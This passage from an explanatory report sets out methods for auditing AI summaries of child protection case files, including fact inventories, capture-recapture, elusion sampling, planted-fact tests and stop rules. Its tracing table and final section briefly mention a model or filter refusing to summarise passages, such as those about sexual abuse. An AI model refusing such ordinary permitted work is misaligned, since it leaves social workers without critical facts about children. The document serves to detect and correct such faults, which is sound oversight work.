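Two practitioners separately read the whole file and list the facts that the summary should convey, with the date, page and severity grade of each. Both must finish before they see the summary, because a fluent summary would influence what they look for. Practice reviews have identified kinds of fact that professionals lost, and these make a useful prompt, but the practitioners should also list anything else that worries them.

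A written rubric keeps the grades consistent. The council could adapt the rubric Fox and colleagues used for medical notes, grading a fact as critical if knowing it would make a competent worker act differently now, such as by arranging a medical examination. Facts that only make sense together, such as baby Sam's bruise and his inability to roll, should count as one item.

Reviewers will disagree even with a rubric. Grossman and Cormack (2020) report in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that, in legal work, two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. Asgari and colleagues gave their reviewers a short online course and admitted only those who then answered every test question correctly. A council could do the same, and have a senior practitioner settle the remaining disagreements.

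#### Estimating what both practitioners missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on two lists of facts:

**Estimated total** = facts on the first list × facts on the second list ÷ facts on both lists

Suppose one practitioner lists 40 facts from a case file and a second lists 36, and 30 facts appear on both lists. The second practitioner found 30 of the first's 40 facts, or 75%. If the second also found 75% of all the facts in the file, the file contains 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 facts. Together they listed 46 different facts, so they probably both missed about two.

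Computer scientists have tested this idea in simulations, to decide when people screening research papers can stop reading, but using it on case files is a proposal. The method assumes that the two practitioners miss facts independently, and they may not. If the file also contains 12 facts about older siblings that neither practitioner would think to list, the true total is 60, but the formula still gives 48. A summary with 36 of the facts would then appear to have 75% recall when its true recall is 60%.

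The two readers should be less likely to miss the same facts if one is a social worker and the other a health visitor, or if one starts from the oldest entry and the other from the newest. Whoever compares their lists also needs to take care, because overlooking three matches would cut the overlap to 27 and raise the estimate to 53.

### Scoring the summary

A third person compares the summary with the inventory and marks each fact as kept, softened or missing. Sam's second summary calls the bruise a "small mark", so that fact would be marked as softened. The agency should report softened facts separately but count a softened critical fact as lost when calculating recall. With 16 critical facts kept, two softened and two missing, recall is 80% by this rule, or 90% if softened facts count as kept.

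The scorer should not know who or what wrote the summary. Grossman and Cormack cite several studies showing that reviewers' judgements change when they know where a document came from. The council could include some summaries written by staff and score them against the same inventories, which would also show how much staff leave out.

An agency would also benefit from scoring both the model's draft and the version the social worker signed. If the signed version contains more of the facts, checking works. If it contains fewer, workers are deleting facts that the model had kept.

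### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditors check 100 critical facts and find that the summaries kept every one. The true loss rate could still be about 3%. If it were exactly 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no losses about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians use a shortcut for this, the rule of three:

**Highest plausible loss rate after no losses** = 3 ÷ number of facts checked

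A file may contain many critical facts, so even a 3% loss rate can leave many summaries incomplete. With 20 critical facts, the chance that the summary loses at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

Both calculations assume that the model loses each fact independently. Real losses tend to cluster, because one unreadable scan or failed search can remove several facts from the same file. Clustering can be measured as a correlation, where 0 means that losing one fact doesn't change the chance of losing another in the same file, and 1 means that the model keeps or loses all of them together. If a model loses 5% of facts overall and the correlation is 0.1, then once it has lost one fact in a file, each of the others has a 14.5% chance of being missing too.

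**Effective sample size** = facts checked ÷ (1 + (facts per file − 1) × correlation)

An audit of 30 files with 20 critical facts each covers 600 facts. If losses within the same file have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 600 ÷ 2.9, or about 207. If the auditors find no losses, the highest plausible loss rate is about 1.4%, compared with 0.5% if the 600 facts were independent. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but an agency could estimate its own from its first audit.

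Counting files rather than facts avoids the problem. A social worker mainly needs to know how likely it is that the summary she is reading lacks something critical, and the rule of three works for that as well. If an audit of 30 files finds no critical omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% of files. With 60 files, it could be as high as about 5%. For the same total number of facts, checking more files gives a more precise result than checking more facts per file.

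### Sampling what the summary left out

Practitioners can read all of an average Toronto case, but a file of many volumes might have 12,000 sentences that the summary didn't use. Checking them all would take about 28 hours at the speed of the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. They use software to find likely documents, and many then run an elusion test, which means checking a random sample of the documents that the software discarded. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that turn out to be relevant. Applied to a summary, the test has three steps:

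1. An auditor reads 400 of the 12,000 unused sentences, chosen at random, and finds that four contain risk indicators. Elusion is 4 ÷ 400, or 1%.
2. If 1% of all the unused sentences contain risk indicators, the summary lost about 120.
3. If the summary kept 80, its recall is 80 ÷ (80 + 120), or 40%.

Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can be as low as 1% even when recall is poor. Grossman and Cormack explain that a court can't judge a search by elusion alone, because if 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds no documents also has an elusion of 1%. The law firm Sidley describes a US case in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones. That rate, 0.08%, implied about 530 relevant documents among the 660,000 discarded.

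Estimates based on a few finds are also imprecise. If a reviewer finds four lost indicators in 400 sentences, the total could be anywhere from 33 to 305, so recall could be between 21% and 71%. Reading 1,600 sentences and finding 16 would narrow the recall range to between 29% and 54%, but would take nearly four hours instead of one. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which three finds in 1,078 documents mean that anywhere from 60 to 810 documents could have been missed. The 120 lost indicators are also mentions, and some may repeat the same fact, because several entries can refer to the same old injury.

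#### Why the test can flatter a summary

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the elusion test with a stricter one during a real Irish lawsuit. For the stricter test, an independent reviewer judged samples of documents that barristers had marked relevant, marked irrelevant or never read, without knowing which group each document came from. Across the six document requests with results from both tests, the elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher on five and 14 points lower on the other. The largest gap was between 91% recall on the elusion test and 55% on the stricter one.

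Two of the paper's authors, Grossman and Cormack, own the trademark on a rival search method that did better in the same study. But judges have reached similar conclusions. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that courts in two US lawsuits, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone. However, its author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

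The elusion test overstated recall because it relied on the barristers' earlier decisions being correct. Auditors would make the same mistake if they assumed that the summary properly conveys all 80 indicators it kept. If ten are understated, recall falls from 40% to 35%. Auditors who know that every sentence comes from the discarded pile may also expect to find nothing, and so overlook indicators. The agency can test for this by mixing in 100 sentences that contain known risk indicators. If the auditor recognises only 90 of them, the estimate of 120 lost indicators should rise to about 133.

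Random sampling is also bad at finding one decisive fact. If only one of the 12,000 sentences describes a bruise, a sample of 400 has a 3% chance of including it. Grossman and Cormack recommend keyword searches of the discarded material as well, because a search that misses an important class of documents is deficient even if its recall is high. For a case file, the auditor could search the unused sentences for words such as "bruise", "mark" and "police", and for the names of siblings and former partners.

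### Planting facts and swapping details

An agency can plant a critical fact in an invented case file, generate a summary and check whether the fact is there. Practitioners reviewing a real file can miss important facts or disagree about which ones matter. An invented file avoids both problems because its writer knows what it contains. Fox and colleagues used known errors to test automatic checks on medical notes, and Asgari and colleagues used a deliberately faulty note in one experiment to see whether a second pass by the model would repair it. Nobody seems to have published a planted-fact test on child protection files.

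The test is most useful when the agency changes one thing at a time. Sam's health visitor could record the bruise at the start, middle or end of a long file, in plain words or as "mark seen, mum says toy", and in Sam's record or his sister's. If the model keeps the fact in 95% of summaries when it comes last and 80% when it comes in the middle, the agency would need about 75 summaries for each position to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can produce these overnight, and someone then only has to check each one for a single fact.

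The audit should also include versions with a harmless fact in the same place, such as a grazed knee on a six-year-old. If the model includes the graze as reliably as the bruise, it may simply be reporting every injury. That is safe in a short file, but the model may not keep doing it when space is tight.

Invented files are usually tidier than real ones, with no pasted text or unreadable scans, and a planted sentence may stand out from the text around it. The agency needs to fix any loss of planted facts, but it still needs to audit the tool on real files even if the tool keeps them all.

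An agency can use the same invented files for swapped-attribute tests like Rickman's, in which only the person's gender changes. Parker warns that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy. A worker sees only one version of each summary, so only a test like this is likely to reveal the bias.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

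When a critical fact is missing, an auditor should follow it through the software and stop at the first "no":

| Question | What a "no" means | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool extract readable text from the document? | The model never had the fact | Convert the scan again, or have a person read it |
| Did the search pass the passage on? | Retrieval missed it | Return more passages, or supply the whole file |
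| Did the model accept the passage? | The model or a filter refused it | Retry, and put a notice in the summary |
| Did the fact reach the partial summary? | The model lost it in an early stage | Use fewer stages, or copy critical items word for word |
| Did the fact reach the final draft? | The model left it out, or had no room | Change the instructions or the word limit |
| Did the worker keep it? | A person deleted it | Ask why, and look at workload and training |

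Most of the information an audit needs is in the tool's logs, which the supplier may control. A council should therefore secure access to them in the purchase contract.

If the model received the fact but left it out, the auditor can rerun the summary ten times. A model that drops the fact every time probably needs different instructions. If it drops the fact in two runs out of ten, the cause is closer to chance, and combining two summaries could cut the omission rate from 20% to about 4%, as long as the runs are independent. The agency should also look for the same cause in other files. One unreadable scan of a health visitor's note could mean the tool can't read any of that service's notes.

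### After every change of model or prompt

An audit's results apply only to the version of the tool the agency tested. Asgari and colleagues compared each new set-up with a baseline on the same consultations and aimed to change one thing at a time, so they could attribute any difference to that change. Some apparent improvements made the notes worse. For example, a new template-driven method produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than one of their best earlier prompts.

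An agency can copy this by keeping a set of files frozen at a certain date, with their finished inventories. When the supplier changes the model, the software summarises the same files again and staff score only the new summaries. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance, because a hosted model can change without anyone at the council noticing.

Comparing only the total number of omissions can hide new ones. Suppose the old version of a summariser omitted 30 of 600 facts and the new one omits 24. The new version may have recovered 20 facts and lost 14 that the old one kept, in which case the overall improvement could easily be due to chance. The 14 new omissions are worth checking closely, especially if any of them is critical.

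The agency should also add some fresh files each time. Otherwise staff may keep adjusting the prompt until it works better on the fixed set but no better on other files.

### Privacy and staff time

Auditors have to read intimate records about families they don't work with. The council should cover this in its data protection impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks, and should keep the inventories as secure as the files. Removing names protects families but can cause the model to make mistakes, as it did in the Toronto study. Essex County Council decided that anonymising its auditors' reports would make the model's output worse, so it encrypted the data and ran the model on a server in the UK. Invented files are safer than real ones to share with a supplier.

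When an agency uses digital scribes, protecting privacy can conflict with auditing. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), NHS England advises organisations to delete recordings and transcripts once someone has verified the summary, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool. If a council deletes every recording and transcript, it cannot later check what the notes left out. It could keep a random 5% of recordings for three months, for auditing only, and tell families that it does so.

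Auditors may also find a risk indicator that a child's current social worker has never seen. They should tell the worker or the duty manager that day, without waiting for the audit to finish.

Staff time is the main cost. For an average Toronto case, two practitioners might each need three hours to read the file and list the facts. Settling the inventory might take another hour, and scoring the summary one more. At eight hours per file, 60 files would take 480 hours, or about 65 working days. At Essex's pace of 20 cases a month, the audit would take three months. These hours are guesses. Medical audits are cheaper because the records are shorter. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note to check short consultations.

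Parker found that stretched resources encourage councils to move quickly, which affects the quality of their evidence. But if a tool saved an hour on each of 2,000 summaries a year, the first audit would take about a quarter of the time saved. Later audits would take much less time, because the inventories would already exist and scoring 60 new summaries would take about 60 hours. Several councils using the same product could also share a set of invented files.

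### When to stop using the tool

Before it sees any results, the agency should decide which ones would make it stop using the tool, because managers who have already bought a product and promised savings will find reasons to tolerate poor results. Essex County Council's ethics committee advised setting clear success criteria at the start of any test, and suggested a small-scale introduction, such as 5% to 10%, for tools that passed.

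Published bands for rating risk are too broad for this purpose. Asgari and colleagues adapted theirs from medical device rules and rated an error's likelihood as medium if it was between 10% and 60%. A tool that lost a critical fact in one file in nine would get the same likelihood rating as a tool that did so in one file in two.

Suppose a council decides that it could accept critical losses in up to 5% of files. With 60 files drawn at random, it could use this rule:

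| Files with a critical loss | What the result suggests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | The true rate is probably below 5% | Continue |
| One to six | The true rate could be above or below 5% | Restrict use and audit more files |
| Seven or more | The true rate is very probably above 5% | Stop |

If the true loss rate were 5%, the council would stop the tool by mistake about 3% of the time. If it were 15%, seven or more files would show a loss 82% of the time. The rule is weaker for small groups of files, because finding no losses in 20 long files would still be compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

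In the middle row, a manager who wants evidence of danger before giving up a useful tool would keep using it after four losses, while one who wants evidence of safety would suspend it. Restricting the tool to workers who also read the file is a compromise, but it loses much of the time saved. The comparison with staff summaries also matters. If staff lose a critical fact in 20% of their own summaries, withdrawing a tool that does so in 10% of files could leave children worse off, even though the tool fails the 5% test.

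Some faults should lead the council to suspend the tool, whatever its overall omission rate. If the auditors find that it can't read one hospital's reports, or that it refuses to summarise passages about sexual abuse, the council should stop using it for the affected files until the supplier has fixed the fault and staff have repeated the test.

One named person, such as the council's principal social worker, needs the authority to suspend the tool without waiting for a committee. That person also needs a record of which version of the tool produced each summary. If the council stops using a version because it omits injuries from summaries, staff will have to find every open case it summarised and read the original file, starting with the youngest children.
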